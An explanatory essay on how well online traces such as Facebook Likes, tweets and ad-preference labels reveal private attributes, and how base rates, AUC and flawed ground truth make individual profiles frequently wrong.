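# How far online traces reveal private attributes, and what follows when a profile is wrong

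## What profiling infers and how its errors are measured

Profiling is the automated inference of personal facts from the records people leave when they use online services. These records, called online traces, include likes, posts, page visits and login times. The facts to be inferred are called attributes. Some are simple, such as age, and others are harder to determine, such as willingness to pay, which is the highest price a person would accept for something. Platforms profile their users to sell adverts and to decide who may see what. Data brokers, firms that gather and resell personal data, profile people they have never dealt with, and sellers can profile customers to set prices.

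Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, reviewed 327 studies and found fourteen attributes that researchers had inferred with some success from traces such as tweets, call logs and listening habits. Gender appears in 241 of the studies and age in 157, but income in only 13. One annual series of contests produced 105 of the gender papers, so the counts probably reflect which labels researchers had available more than what firms want to know. Researchers used to need a separate classifier for each attribute, trained on people whose attribute they already knew. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* that large language models don't need this step. A profiler can give the model someone's posts and ask it to infer the attributes.

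### From a person to a decision

A platform might try to infer one attribute, age, for a 41-year-old nurse whose teenage son borrows her tablet. Her records reflect her age only indirectly. She logs in after night shifts and follows a page about mortgages, and on some evenings her account plays three hours of gaming videos that her son chose. The platform's classifier turns these records into a score and assigns a label, perhaps "under 18", if the score is above some threshold. The effect depends on how the label is used. An advert for exam revision would do her no harm, but a restriction may shut her out of part of the service until she proves her age. A student discount would please her and cost the seller money.

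Profiling can fail at the first step because there is no usable trace. *Who Makes Trends?* (2017) describes an attempt to infer Twitter users' gender, race and age from their profile pictures. Some users had kept the default image, some had pictures with no recognisable face or with several faces, and some had changed their picture since the researchers collected the tweets. Names were not a reliable alternative, since 66% of users in an earlier dataset had not given a proper one.

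A trace may also belong to somebody else. The son's videos are an example, and shared devices cause the same problem in data brokers' files. Even a phone that nobody borrows holds data about other people. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, built an app that passed contacts, calendar entries, current location and ten photos to language models, then showed each of 465 participants five inferences about themselves. Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences as completely accurate and 17.8% as extremely inaccurate. Some of the errors were true of a person close to the phone's owner, and almost a quarter of all the inferences concerned "the user or someone close to them". Such errors may not matter much to an advertiser, but they make an age check wrong.

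People also write for an audience. For *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014) ran an online game in which players guessed the sex and age of 200 Dutch Twitter users from 20 to 40 tweets each. One 16-year-old boy's tweets were full of hearts, and 77% of the 181 players who saw them took him for a girl. He talked mostly with female friends and may have picked up their style. For 16% of users, most players guessed the wrong sex, and for 10.5% of users both the majority and an automatic classifier were wrong. Nguyen and colleagues wondered whether any system using language alone could do much better. That doubt seems fair for a few dozen tweets, though a longer history or other kinds of trace might well improve accuracy.

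Deliberate disguise is harder still. A common approach is to look for traces that people leave without thinking, such as a browsing history, because these are difficult to fake. Hinds and Joinson call them behavioural residue. This approach doesn't help in the nurse's case, because her son's viewing is also residue.

Profiles can also be wrong because their data are out of date. In *Is Facebook's advertising data accurate enough for use in social science research?*, Grow, Perrotta and colleagues (2022) recruited 137,224 survey participants through Facebook adverts, each aimed at one sex, one age group and one region. The advert a person clicked showed how Facebook had classified them, and the researchers checked this against the person's survey answers. Of the people Facebook placed in London, only 66% said they lived there, and most of the rest lived in the surrounding regions. Grow and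 colleagues suspect daily commuting and recent house moves, and note that their adverts defined London as a circle with a 17-mile radius, which doesn't match the city's actual shape. The nurse, who had moved but still worked at a London hospital, could have been misplaced for either of the first two reasons.

Newer systems can record temporary symptoms as permanent diagnostic traits. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found that the product's memory feature did this. ChatGPT created more than 95% of the memory entries without a request from the user.

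London also shows how a trace can be only a proxy. Where a phone spends the day is often good evidence of where its owner lives, but it is a different fact. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) lists several reasons why a careful reader might doubt an attribute that a model has extracted from a conversation. One is that the attribute rests on a temporary task, but a person who asks for help with a wedding speech need not be getting married. Another is that the model has combined several weak clues into a stronger claim than they support. How strongly a clue supports a claim can be calculated.

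### What a label is worth

Suppose that 5% of users have some trait, and that a classifier gives the right answer for 90% of the people who have it and for 90% of the people who lack it. Most readers would expect its labels to be right about nine times in ten. Among 1,000 users the counts come out like this:

| | Have the trait | Lack the trait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 45 | 95 | 140 |
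| Not labelled | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Suppose 50 people in a group of 1,000 have a trait, and a classifier mislabels 10% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. It correctly gives the label to 45 people with the trait and wrongly gives it to 95 without it, so about 32% of the 140 people labelled have the trait. The false positives outnumber the true positives because there are nineteen times as many people without the trait as with it.

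Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation. It turns a prior, the belief about a person before the evidence, into a posterior, the belief after it:

P(trait | label) = P(label | trait) × P(trait) ÷ P(label)

The probability that a labelled person has the trait is therefore 0.90 × 0.05 ÷ 0.14, or 0.32, where 0.14 is the share of all users who receive the label, rightly or wrongly. The calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. Before the label, the odds are 1 to 19. The label is nine times as likely for a person with the trait as for a person without it, so the odds become 9 to 19. A second, independent clue of equal strength would bring them to 81 to 19, a probability of 81%. Combining clues this way goes wrong when they are not independent. Two gaming videos watched on the same tablet in the same evening have one cause, the son, so a profiler that multiplies the odds by nine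 for each video counts the same evidence twice.

The table also contains most of the common error measures. The base rate is the share of the population that has the attribute, here 5%. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of people with the attribute whom the classifier labels, here 45 of 50, or 90%. The hit rate, or precision, is the share of labelled people who have the attribute, here 32%. Lift is the hit rate divided by the base rate, here about 6.4, and measures the improvement over picking people at random. An advertiser who pays per viewer would find a lift of 6.4 very useful. If the label triggers a restriction, however, the same classifier wrongly restricts about two people for each person it correctly restricts. To raise the hit rate to 90% without losing sensitivity, it would have to mislabel only about one in 190 people without the attribute, instead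 of one in ten.

Plain accuracy, the share of all people whom the classifier gets right, does not show any of this. It is 90% in the example, and a classifier that labelled nobody would score 95%. Similarly, in real data from the United Kingdom, Facebook's age group matched the survey answer for 94% of the participants whom Grow and colleagues recruited, but only 75% of those classed as 18 to 24 gave an age in that range. Facebook correctly classed 99% of the participants who did give an age in that range. Young adults made up only 7% of the British sample, so misclassifying a small share of the much larger older groups was enough to make a quarter of the 18-to-24 labels wrong. The lift for that label is still above ten.

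Many classifiers produce a score, and whoever uses it chooses the threshold. Researchers often report the AUC for these classifiers, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the attribute scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The base rate doesn't affect the AUC, because the comparison always takes one person from each group. This makes the AUC convenient for comparing methods but misleading for judging labels. The classifier in the example has an AUC of 0.90 if ties count as half. Its AUC would be the same whether half of all users had the trait or one in 200 did, but its hit rate would be 90% in the first case and about 4% in the second.

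For numerical attributes, the usual measure is the correlation, r, which runs from -1 to 1 and shows how closely predicted and measured values move together. Its square is the share of variance that the prediction explains. In *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*, Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016) paid people to guess the ages of 826 Twitter users, with nine people guessing each user's age from 20 tweets. The averaged guesses correlated with true age at 0.63, which explains about 40% of the variance, and missed by six years on average. They were too low for older users in particular. Correlation can hide this kind of error, since guesses that were all exactly ten years too low would still give an r of 1.

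A profiler is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the people to whom it assigns a 70% chance of having a trait should have it. Attaching 90% confidence to the labels in the example would be bad calibration, because the correct figure is 32%. Calibration alone does not make a profiler useful. If 5% of users have a trait, a profiler that gave every user a 5% chance would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish the users who have the trait from those who don't.

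Evidence on how far to trust stated confidence is mixed. The paid guessers in Flekova and colleagues' study also rated their certainty from 1 to 5. For gender, their accuracy differed little across average ratings between 1 and 3. *Social-HUMINT* (2026) reports systematic underconfidence in a language-model system whose inferences 14 people checked against their own lives. The model's confidence averaged 0.68 points below the participants' ratings overall and 1.54 points below them for career trajectory. The model may be underconfident, but a participant's rating out of five doesn't measure how often the model is right, and generous raters would produce the same gap.

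### What counts as the truth

Each of these measures needs ground truth, a value to check the inference against, which is usually what the person reported. *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025) took its labels from flairs, the short tags that Reddit users attach to their own names. It acknowledges that users can lie in their flairs and that some use a word for gender that others use for sex. People can also misreport their age, both to Facebook, which relies on the age users supply, and in the surveys used to check its data. When a survey participant says 50 and Facebook lists the same person as 23, one of the two self-reports is false, and Grow and colleagues say their data cannot show which.

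Some researchers have other people label the users rather than asking the users themselves. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), a test on 263 users of X (formerly Twitter), based its gender labels on pronouns, first names and selfies, and its race labels mainly on how people looked in selfies. When a model's prediction from the same selfie matches the label, it matches an onlooker's impression, which may differ from how the person identifies.

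To measure how replacing self-reported gender with guesses affects accuracy, Flekova and colleagues trained two gender classifiers on the tweets of the same 2,607 users, one with the users' self-reports as labels and the other with the guessers' majority vote. They then tested both against the self-reports of other users. Accuracy fell from 85.3% with self-reported labels to 83.4% with guessed ones, and nearly all of the loss was among men. The classifier trained on self-reports correctly identified 86% of men, while the one trained on guesses identified 79%, because the guessers had tended to mistake men for women and the classifier reproduced their error.

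Language models increased the demand for data labelled with many attributes at once, and *SPARC* (2026) describes how the main datasets of Reddit users were labelled. RedDust covers more than 300,000 users, whose labels come from searching for phrases in which people disclose a fact about themselves. This method works at scale but covers only people who disclose such facts, and a profiler that does well on them may do worse on people who don't. PersonalReddit contains 520 real profiles that annotators labelled by hand, and its creators have not released it because the profiles are sensitive.

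Inventing the people avoids that problem. Yukhymenko and colleagues wrote 300 fictional profiles with eight attributes each and had language models post 7,823 comments in character, so the true attributes were known in advance. Human checkers labelled what a reader could infer from the comments and kept only the labels that matched the profiles, which left 1,110 of the 2,400 attributes. The test omits the rest, for which the comments gave the checkers either no usable clue or a misleading one. A high score therefore shows that a model can read a true clue where there is one, but not how often real people leave such clues. Yukhymenko and colleagues found close agreement between their results and those on PersonalReddit, but this does not answer that question, since annotators chose what to label there as well.

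### Learning nothing and learning something false

British data on Twitter allow a rare comparison of computed estimates with survey answers. In 2015, interviewers for the British Social Attitudes Survey, which draws a random sample of adults, asked 4,328 people whether they had a personal Twitter account. Of these, 794 said they did, and after weighting, 57% of the account holders were men. An earlier estimate of the share of men, computed from first names in the profiles of about 30,000 British accounts, was 48.8%.

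That method had found no usable name for 86% of the accounts. Two things could explain the gap, and the survey can't distinguish between them. Men may have been less inclined to put a first name in their profile, in which case the method left them unlabeled but mislabeled no one. If the survey figure held for those accounts, men would need to be only 58% of the nameless ones to explain the whole difference without a single wrong label. Alternatively, some men may have used female pseudonyms, so that the method labeled them as women.

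The two kinds of failure are easier to tell apart for occupation. The method assigned users to social classes by searching their profiles for job titles. It overstated the lower managerial and professional class by 5.1 percentage points, most likely because that class includes artists, singers and dancers, and many people who list such words are describing a hobby. It understated the class of electricians and plumbers by 5.6 points, apparently because people in those trades seldom mention them on Twitter. Age estimates came from phrases such as "born in" followed by a year, and they made the user base look much too young. Part of that gap arose because Twitter admitted users from 13 while the survey covered only adults, but the estimates also undercounted older users. All of these comparisons are between group totals, where opposite errors about individuals can cancel out, so even a close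 match would not show that the method had classified any particular person correctly.

A plumber who never mentions work gives a profiler no evidence about their occupation, provided that people in all occupations are equally likely to leave it out. By Bayes' rule, the posterior then equals the prior, and a profiler that detects the lack of evidence can use the base rate. Some systems try to build in this check. *GraphProfiler* (2026) instructs its model to answer "Unknown" when a user's texts do not support an inference, and not to guess from stereotypes. An omission is itself evidence, however, when some groups make it more often than others. If men leave out their first names more often than women do, a missing name is weak evidence that the user is a man.

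An office worker who writes "singer" in her profile makes the estimate worse than if she had revealed nothing, because the false label moves it away from the truth. An observer cannot distinguish her label from an accurate one. A seller that knows it has learned nothing about a customer's willingness to pay can charge its standard price, but a seller with a false profile quotes the wrong price and has no sign that the profile is false.

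A profiler can allow for such cases in advance. For the trait that 5% of users have, suppose that one account in five has traces from an unrelated person, as might happen on a borrowed tablet. For those accounts, the label carries no information, so the chance that the user has the trait stays at 5%. For the other four fifths, it is 32%. The overall chance for a labelled user is the weighted average, a little under 27%, but a profiler that does not know how many accounts have someone else's traces cannot calculate it.

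## Predicting private traits from Facebook Likes

Many studies of what online traces reveal use Facebook data from myPersonality, an app that David Stillwell of the University of Cambridge owned. Its users took psychological tests and agreed to share their answers and parts of their profiles with researchers. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used the data in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* to find out how much a profiler could infer from Likes alone. A Like is a click that endorses something on Facebook, such as a band, a brand or a friend's post. At the time, anyone could see a user's Likes by default.

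The study covered 58,466 volunteers from the United States. Their average age was about 26, and 62% were women. They had an average of 170 Likes each, with a median of 68.

The data used to check the predictions varied in quality. Most of it came from profiles and questionnaires, and some groups were small; only 766 people said whether their parents had stayed together until they were 21. For ethnic origin, the researchers looked at the profile pictures of 7,000 users, so this part of the study tests whether Likes match an onlooker's impression. For sexual orientation, they used the profile field "Interested in", where 4.3% of the men and 2.4% of the women named only their own sex. A gay man who had entered "women" would count as straight, and a man who had left the field blank would be left out. The results therefore apply to people who had stated an orientation, but the privacy worry is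 mostly about people who hadn't.

### From Likes to predictions

Kosinski and colleagues began with a table that had a row for each volunteer and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. Each cell held a 1 if the volunteer had that Like and a 0 if not. About 10 million of the more than 3 billion cells held a 1.

The researchers then compressed the table with singular value decomposition, a method that combines columns that tend to go together into a smaller number of dimensions, called components. If people who like one rapper usually like two others as well, a single component can hold most of the information in all three columns. The researchers kept the 100 strongest components, so 100 numbers described each user. For sexual orientation, drug use and parents' separation, they kept only 30 because they had this information for fewer users.

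The last step was ordinary regression. For a numerical attribute such as age, the prediction is a weighted sum:

age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

Here the Cs are the user's component scores, and the regression finds the values of α and the βs that best fit users of known age. For attributes with two values, such as gender, logistic regression turns a similar sum into a probability. The researchers fitted each model on nine tenths of the users and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had tested on every tenth.

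Few of the useful Likes were obviously related to the trait they predicted. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had Likes for explicitly gay pages, so the model had to rely on popular but weak clues such as "Britney Spears" and "Desperate Housewives". "Thunderstorms" and "Curly Fries" were among the best predictors of high intelligence. A user who wanted to hide a trait would have trouble knowing which Likes to remove. Even one randomly chosen Like gave better predictions than guessing, and each further Like improved them less than the one before.

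### What an AUC of 0.88 means

According to the paper's abstract, the model distinguished gay from straight men in 88% of cases, African Americans from white Americans in 95%, and Democrats from Republicans in 85%. These figures are AUCs, so each gives the share of pairs, made up of one person from each group, that the model ranks correctly. In practice, a profiler assesses one man at a time and doesn't have a pair in which exactly one man is known to be gay.

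Converting an AUC into the share of people classified correctly takes an assumption about how the scores are spread. Suppose that the scores of gay men and of straight men both follow normal curves with the same spread, and that the two averages lie d standard deviations apart. The difference between the scores of a random gay man and a random straight man then has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, which gives

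AUC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. An AUC of 0.88 requires a d of about 1.66. A cut-off halfway between the averages is 0.83 standard deviations from each of them, so it is right for Φ(0.83), or about 80%, of each group.

In a group of 1,000 men, of whom 50 are gay, the cut-off would correctly label about 40 of the gay men, but it would also label about 193 of the 950 straight men as gay. Only 17% of the men it labelled gay would be gay. A stricter cut-off that mislabelled 1% of the straight men would raise that share to 57% but miss about three quarters of the gay men.

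The table below applies the halfway cut-off to the study's other pairs. The AUCs and the shares of users come from Kosinski and colleagues, and the other two columns follow from the assumption of normal curves.

| Label | AUC | Right in each group | Share who have the attribute | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American (or white) | 0.95 | 88% | 16% | 58% |
| Male (or female) | 0.93 | 85% | 38% | 78% |
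| Gay (or straight), men | 0.88 | 80% | 4.3% | 15% |
| Conservative (or liberal) | 0.85 | 77% | 35% | 64% |
| Muslim (or Christian) | 0.82 | 74% | 10% | 24% |
| Lesbian (or straight), women | 0.75 | 68% | 2.4% | 5% |
| Parents separated (or together) | 0.60 | 57% | 44% | 51% |

The last row shows that a detectable difference can be of little use for prediction. Kosinski and colleagues called it remarkable that Likes carry any sign of parents' separation. But 56% of the users had parents who stayed together, so guessing that for everyone would do about as well as the model.

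Later writers have often mistaken the AUCs for accuracy. *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems* (2025) cites the study as predicting attributes including happiness and parental separation "with 85-95% accuracy". Parental separation had an AUC of 0.60, and the result for happiness was a weak correlation.

Real scores may not follow normal curves, but a larger study allows a check. Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2016), in *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals*, repeated the method on 164,883 American users of the same app and gave each label to the 10% of users with the highest scores. They then removed each labelled user's most predictive Likes, one at a time, until the user dropped out of the top 10%. Men labelled gay had to lose an average of 5.7 Likes, with averages of 10.9 for those who were gay and 3.2 for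 those who weren't. These averages imply that about 32% of the labelled men were gay, which is seven times the base rate of 4.6% and slightly more than the 27% that normal curves would give. By the same calculation, the label was correct for only 9% of women labelled lesbian, but for 99% of users labelled female and 99% of users labelled Democrat. So some individual labels are very reliable, provided that the attribute is common and the profiler labels only the people with the highest scores.

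### Age, personality and income

Predicted and actual ages correlated at 0.75, so Likes explained 56% of the variance. Ages in the sample had a standard deviation of 10 years, and the prediction errors still had a standard deviation of about 6.6 years.

Personality was harder to predict. Psychologists commonly describe it by five traits, known as the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.43 for openness and 0.40 for extraversion, so the predictions explained 18% and 16% of the variance. For the other three traits, the correlation was about 0.3 (9% of the variance). It was 0.39 (15%) for intelligence and 0.17 (3%) for life satisfaction.

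Kosinski and colleagues defended the figure for openness by noting that when the same people took the questionnaire twice, their openness scores correlated at only 0.50, which made Likes seem about as informative as the test. That low correlation is partly due to the roughness of the test, which used 20 questions for all five traits. Still, no predictor can closely match a noisy score. If 0.50 is taken as the test's reliability, the standard correction raises the correlation between Likes and the underlying trait to about 0.61. Likes may therefore track openness better than the uncorrected correlation suggests, but would still leave more than 60% of the variance unexplained.

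Two years later, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared computers with friends in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015). Their 86,220 volunteers answered a longer, 100-question questionnaire. Predictions from Likes correlated with the volunteers' own scores at 0.56, and the judgements of their Facebook friends at 0.49. Friends' judgements therefore explained only 24% of the variance, which is a fairly low bar for the computer's 31% to clear. The comparison became famous, and the introduction to a study of political advertising still repeats the estimate that 300 Likes are enough for a computer to judge someone's personality better than their spouse does.

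It isn't clear that computers beat people in general. *Digital data and personality* (2024) pooled studies of computer prediction and studies of human judges separately. Across 42 studies of computer prediction, the average correlation was 0.30. Human judges did better on every trait, from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness. But the pooled figures come from different people and different kinds of trace, whereas Youyou and colleagues compared computers and people within one study. The Youyou result probably shows what a good model can do with a lot of Likes, while the pooled figure for computers shows what a typical model does.

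Three other meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, give similar numbers. Davide Marengo co-wrote all three. *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018) reports average correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. *Predicting Individual Characteristics from Digital Traces on Social Media* (Settanni, Azucar and Marengo) reports 0.34 for personality and 0.37 for psychological well-being, and refers to "remarkable accuracy". *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining* (Marengo and Montag, 2020) also reports 0.34 for personality, but calls it "at best moderate" and concludes that nobody should use such predictions to assess individuals.

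The second reading is better for anyone interested in a particular person. A correlation of 0.34 explains about 12% of the variance. If scores are normally distributed, a person whom the model places in the more extraverted half of the population belongs there 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The agreement between studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because 17 of the 23 studies that Marengo and Montag pooled used myPersonality data. They found that Likes did about as well as other traces, and that predictions improved when researchers combined several kinds of trace or added demographic facts.

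Sellers may care more about income than about personality. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Likes and status updates. The correlation between predicted and actual income was as high as 0.43. Combining these traces with socio-demographic variables raised it to as much as 0.49, which corresponds to 24% of the variance in income. Predictions this accurate are useful for describing a market, but they give only a rough estimate of any one customer's income.

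Researchers have since turned to other behavioural records. Marengo (2023), in *Predicting Big Five personality traits from smartphone data*, found small to moderate associations, with call and text logs the most helpful for extraversion. *From Beats to Breaches* (2026) treats public music playlists as a trace that can expose private attributes. *Deep Beats, Deep Thoughts?* (2026) tried to predict general cognitive ability from what people listened to and describes the inference as modest, so music seems to have the same limits as Likes.

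### The users on whom models disagree

Some users are much easier to predict than others, which a single AUC does not show. Theodoridis, Papadopoulos and Kompatsiaris (2015), in *Assessing the Reliability of Facebook User Profiling*, measured this with the same kind of model and a subset of the same data. They trained 25 models, each on a different random sample of the training users, and had all 25 vote on every user in a test group. Their reliability score for a user is the difference between the number of votes for each of the two labels, divided by 25. A score of 1 means all the models agreed. They counted a score of 0.5 or less as low confidence, which means at most 18 of the 25 models agreed.

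When each model trained on 80% of the available users, the results were as follows.

| Label pair | AUC, all users | Low-confidence users | AUC, low-confidence users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay or straight | 0.83 | 11.8% | 0.57 |
| Single or married | 0.70 | 11.1% | 0.53 |
| Liberal or conservative | 0.77 | 8.6% | 0.54 |
| Christian or Muslim | 0.85 | 14.7% | 0.54 |

For roughly one user in nine, the models were barely better than chance. The models that predicted whether a user was gay or straight all made the same prediction for 70.5% of users, and among those users the AUC was 0.91.

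When each model was trained on only 20% of the users, the low-confidence share rose to about a third for all four pairs, but the overall AUCs barely changed. A company could retrain its model, see the same accuracy and not notice that many users' labels had changed. However, the exact figures for low-confidence users are uncertain. The test group for sexual orientation had about 240 people, and the AUC of 0.57 is based on fewer than 30 of them.

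Theodoridis and colleagues identify these users only by the models' disagreement, which doesn't show what kind of people they are. Chen and colleagues' experiment gives a better idea of who receives a false label. Straight men whom their model labelled gay typically received the label because of about three Likes, out of an average of about 190. Users wrongly labelled Muslim also received the label because of about three Likes, compared with 28 for users who were Muslim. The typical mislabelled user seems to have a few tastes that are more common in another group. There were exceptions. For example, people wrongly labelled as having a very high IQ had to lose more Likes before the model dropped the label than people who really had one.

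A false label could therefore be easy to remove if the user knew which three Likes were responsible and the company used a model where hiding a few Likes was enough. Chen and colleagues also tried naive Bayes, a simple method that treats every Like as independent evidence and so double-counts related ones, as with the son's gaming videos. With this method, users had to hide about 51 Likes on average to lose a label, compared with about seven under the original method.

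Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that companies could choose not to profile users with low reliability scores. This would prevent many errors, and a company loses little by it when it can treat those users like everyone else. It wouldn't help a straight man whose Likes are thoroughly typical of gay men, because all 25 models learn the same pattern and would agree on the wrong answer. Agreement between models also doesn't correct for base rates. Half of the users in the gay-or-straight data were gay, but among ordinary users the share is closer to one in 20, so a much larger proportion of the "gay" labels would be false.

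### When an average gain is enough

An advertiser might argue that it doesn't need to be right about each person, because with a lift of seven a campaign does well even though most of the people who see the advert lack the targeted attribute. This is a good argument for attributes that decide what people buy, unless the advert itself reveals something private. Kosinski and colleagues mention a retailer that predicted pregnancies from shopping records and sent out matching offers. They point out that such vouchers could reveal, or wrongly suggest, an unmarried woman's pregnancy to her family.

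The reply is weaker for personality, because the profiler has to predict the trait and a message written for people with that trait has to work better on them. Suppose an advert written for extraverts wins one extra sale per 100 extraverts and loses one per 100 introverts. An advertiser that could identify extraverts perfectly would gain one sale per 100 people targeted. With a correlation of 0.34 between predicted and actual scores, only 61% of the people targeted would be extraverts. The advertiser would then gain 0.61 sales and lose 0.39 per 100 people, a net gain of 0.22, or about a fifth of the benefit of perfect identification.

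*The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting* (Perla, Maran and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies on both steps, predicting personality from digital footprints and tailoring messages to it. Digital footprints predicted only about 5% of the variance in personality, and tailored messages had negligible effects on behaviour. After adjustment for flaws in how the studies were designed and evaluated, the combined effect was close to zero. The 5% figure is less than half of what the earlier meta-analyses imply, and Perla and colleagues attribute most of the variation in reported accuracy to how rigorous the studies were. Marengo and Montag had examined one aspect of rigour, whether researchers tested their models on new users, and found that it made no significant difference. The exact figure is therefore still open to argument, but the newer estimate weakens the case for personality targeting.

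However, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, a study from January 2025, reports that targeted messages kept an advantage even when people knew about the targeting. Some campaigns could also work even if the average effect is near zero. An advertiser can test its own campaign by showing the tailored advert to one random group and an ordinary advert to another, without knowing whether any single profile is true.

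## The labels Facebook and Twitter gave their users

The studies of Likes tested models that researchers had built. Platforms also build their own profiles of users, and some let users see them. Facebook had a page called "Your ad preferences", which listed the interests and other categories that advertisers could use to reach a person, and Google had a similar one. Researchers call these pages ad preference managers, and can check the labels simply by asking people to open the page and judge them.

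### What Pew's respondents found

*Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (Hitlin and Rainie, 2019) describes the best-known check of this sort. In September 2018, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked a representative sample of 963 adult Facebook users to log in, open the page and answer questions about it. Pew had no access to the accounts, so the results depend on what people said they saw.

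Facebook had listed categories for 88% of the users surveyed, and a third had 21 or more. About three quarters (74%) had not known that the list existed. When asked how well it reflected their interests, 13% of users said very accurately, 46% somewhat accurately, and 27% not very or not at all accurately. Among users with a list, about two thirds found it at least somewhat accurate and three in ten did not. These figures don't show what share of the categories were correct, because someone with thirty categories, ten of them wrong, could reasonably call the list accurate or inaccurate.

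The political labels are easier to interpret because each person had only one. Facebook had assigned one to 51% of users, split fairly evenly between liberals, moderates and conservatives. Of these users, 73% said the label described them very or somewhat accurately and 27% disagreed. With three labels of about equal size, a random label would match a person's own description about a third of the time, so Facebook did much better than chance. But "somewhat accurate" is a generous standard, and some moderates may have accepted "liberal" as a label. The survey also doesn't show how many people without a label had firm political views, so it can't be used to calculate the sensitivity.

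Facebook had also given 21% of users a "multicultural affinity", almost always with African American, Hispanic or Asian American culture. It had no such category for white culture. Facebook said it assigned these labels to people whose activity "aligns with" a culture, so a white user could correctly have one. Even by that standard, 37% of the people with a label said they felt no strong affinity with the group. The labels were a worse guide to ethnicity, since 57% said they belonged to the group and 39% said they did not. But each of the three groups makes up less than a fifth of US adults, so people with a label were still at least 2.8 times as likely as US adults in general to belong to the group it named.

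### How scrolling becomes an interest

Aafaq Sabir, Evan Lafontaine and Anupam Das of North Carolina State University looked for the source of such errors in a 2022 study, which the university summarised in *New Study Reveals Why Facebook Ads Can Miss Target*. They created 14 Facebook accounts, controlled everything each one did and recorded which interests Facebook inferred. Scrolling through a page was enough for Facebook to infer an interest in its subject, even if the account didn't like or post anything. The researchers judged 33.22% of the inferred interests to be inaccurate or irrelevant.

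Facebook seemed to register the topic of an activity but not its context. eMarketer's *Meta’s ad targeting may be producing inaccurate results, study suggests* reports that after a visit to Apple Inc.'s page, Facebook listed the fruit as an interest, and after a hostile comment on a Harry Potter post, it listed the franchise and its stars.

Facebook gave users a reason for each interest. *Facebook Use of Sensitive Data for Advertising in Europe* (2018) examined 5.5 million assigned interests and found six standard explanations, such as that the user had clicked on a related advert or installed an app. One was only that Facebook thought the interest might be relevant "based on what you do on Facebook". Sabir and colleagues compared the explanations with what their accounts had actually done and found the explanations too general and sometimes misleading.

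The researchers then asked 146 people to judge the interests listed in their own Facebook accounts, and they rejected 29.3% of those interests. MediaPost's *Facebook Interest Category Targeting Up To 33% Inaccurate, Research Finds* reports that the participants came from the United States, Europe and India, and that 65.8% had never visited their interest profile.

Even a true label can be useless if the platform infers interests too readily. *How to measure musical preference on Facebook?* (2020) found that Facebook had linked 81% of respondents to rock music, a larger share than said they liked it, and about a quarter to classical music, the least common genre. A label that covers 81% of people can't have a lift above 1.23, which means that people with the label are at most 1.23 times as likely to like rock as respondents overall, even if every rock fan has it.

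### Rating one interest at a time

*Quantity vs. Quality* (Bashir, Farooq and colleagues, 2019) compared the profiles that Google, Facebook and two data brokers held on 220 participants, 82 of them students in Pakistan and the rest people in the United States. Participants installed a browser extension that copied their profiles. Facebook had an average of 524 interests per person, and Google had 42. Each participant rated 20 randomly chosen interests on a five-point scale, but the extension could not show them interests from one of the brokers.

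Participants were strongly interested in only 27% of the labels they saw. Even when the middle of the scale also counts as relevant, slightly more than half of the participants found fewer than half of their labels relevant. No platform did better than the others.

A typical participant therefore rejected about half of the interests, compared with 29% in Sabir and colleagues' study. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers worded the question, since people can find a topic mildly relevant but not call it an interest. This makes the exact error rate uncertain, but false or empty labels were common in both studies.

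Some of the errors may have been outdated interests. The extension also collected up to 100 days of browsing history, which could account for less than 9% of the interests in a typical Facebook profile. For Google, browsing and searches together accounted for 45%. Bashir and colleagues suggest that Google may remove old interests more readily, while Facebook appeared to let profiles grow indefinitely. Data from other companies or devices could also explain the gap.

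### Twitter's guesses at gender

Twitter also showed users the gender it had on file for them. For *A little bird told me your gender* (2021), Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues posted a survey on Twitter in May 2020 with directions for finding this entry, and 109 people replied. The entry was wrong for 21 of them, or 19%.

The error rate for Twitter's inferences is probably higher than that figure. Sixteen respondents said they had given Twitter their gender themselves, and Twitter's entry was right for 15 of them. Excluding all 16, the error rate is 20 out of 93, or 22%. Another 61% of the sample didn't know whether they had ever provided their gender, so some of the remaining correct entries may also have come from the users themselves.

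Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues expected Twitter to mistake gay men for women more often than it did straight men. Twitter's gender label was wrong for 6 of the 24 gay men and 2 of the 25 straight men. They regard this as confirmation, but the numbers are too small to confirm it. If orientation made no difference, at least six of the eight errors would still fall among the gay men about 11% of the time.

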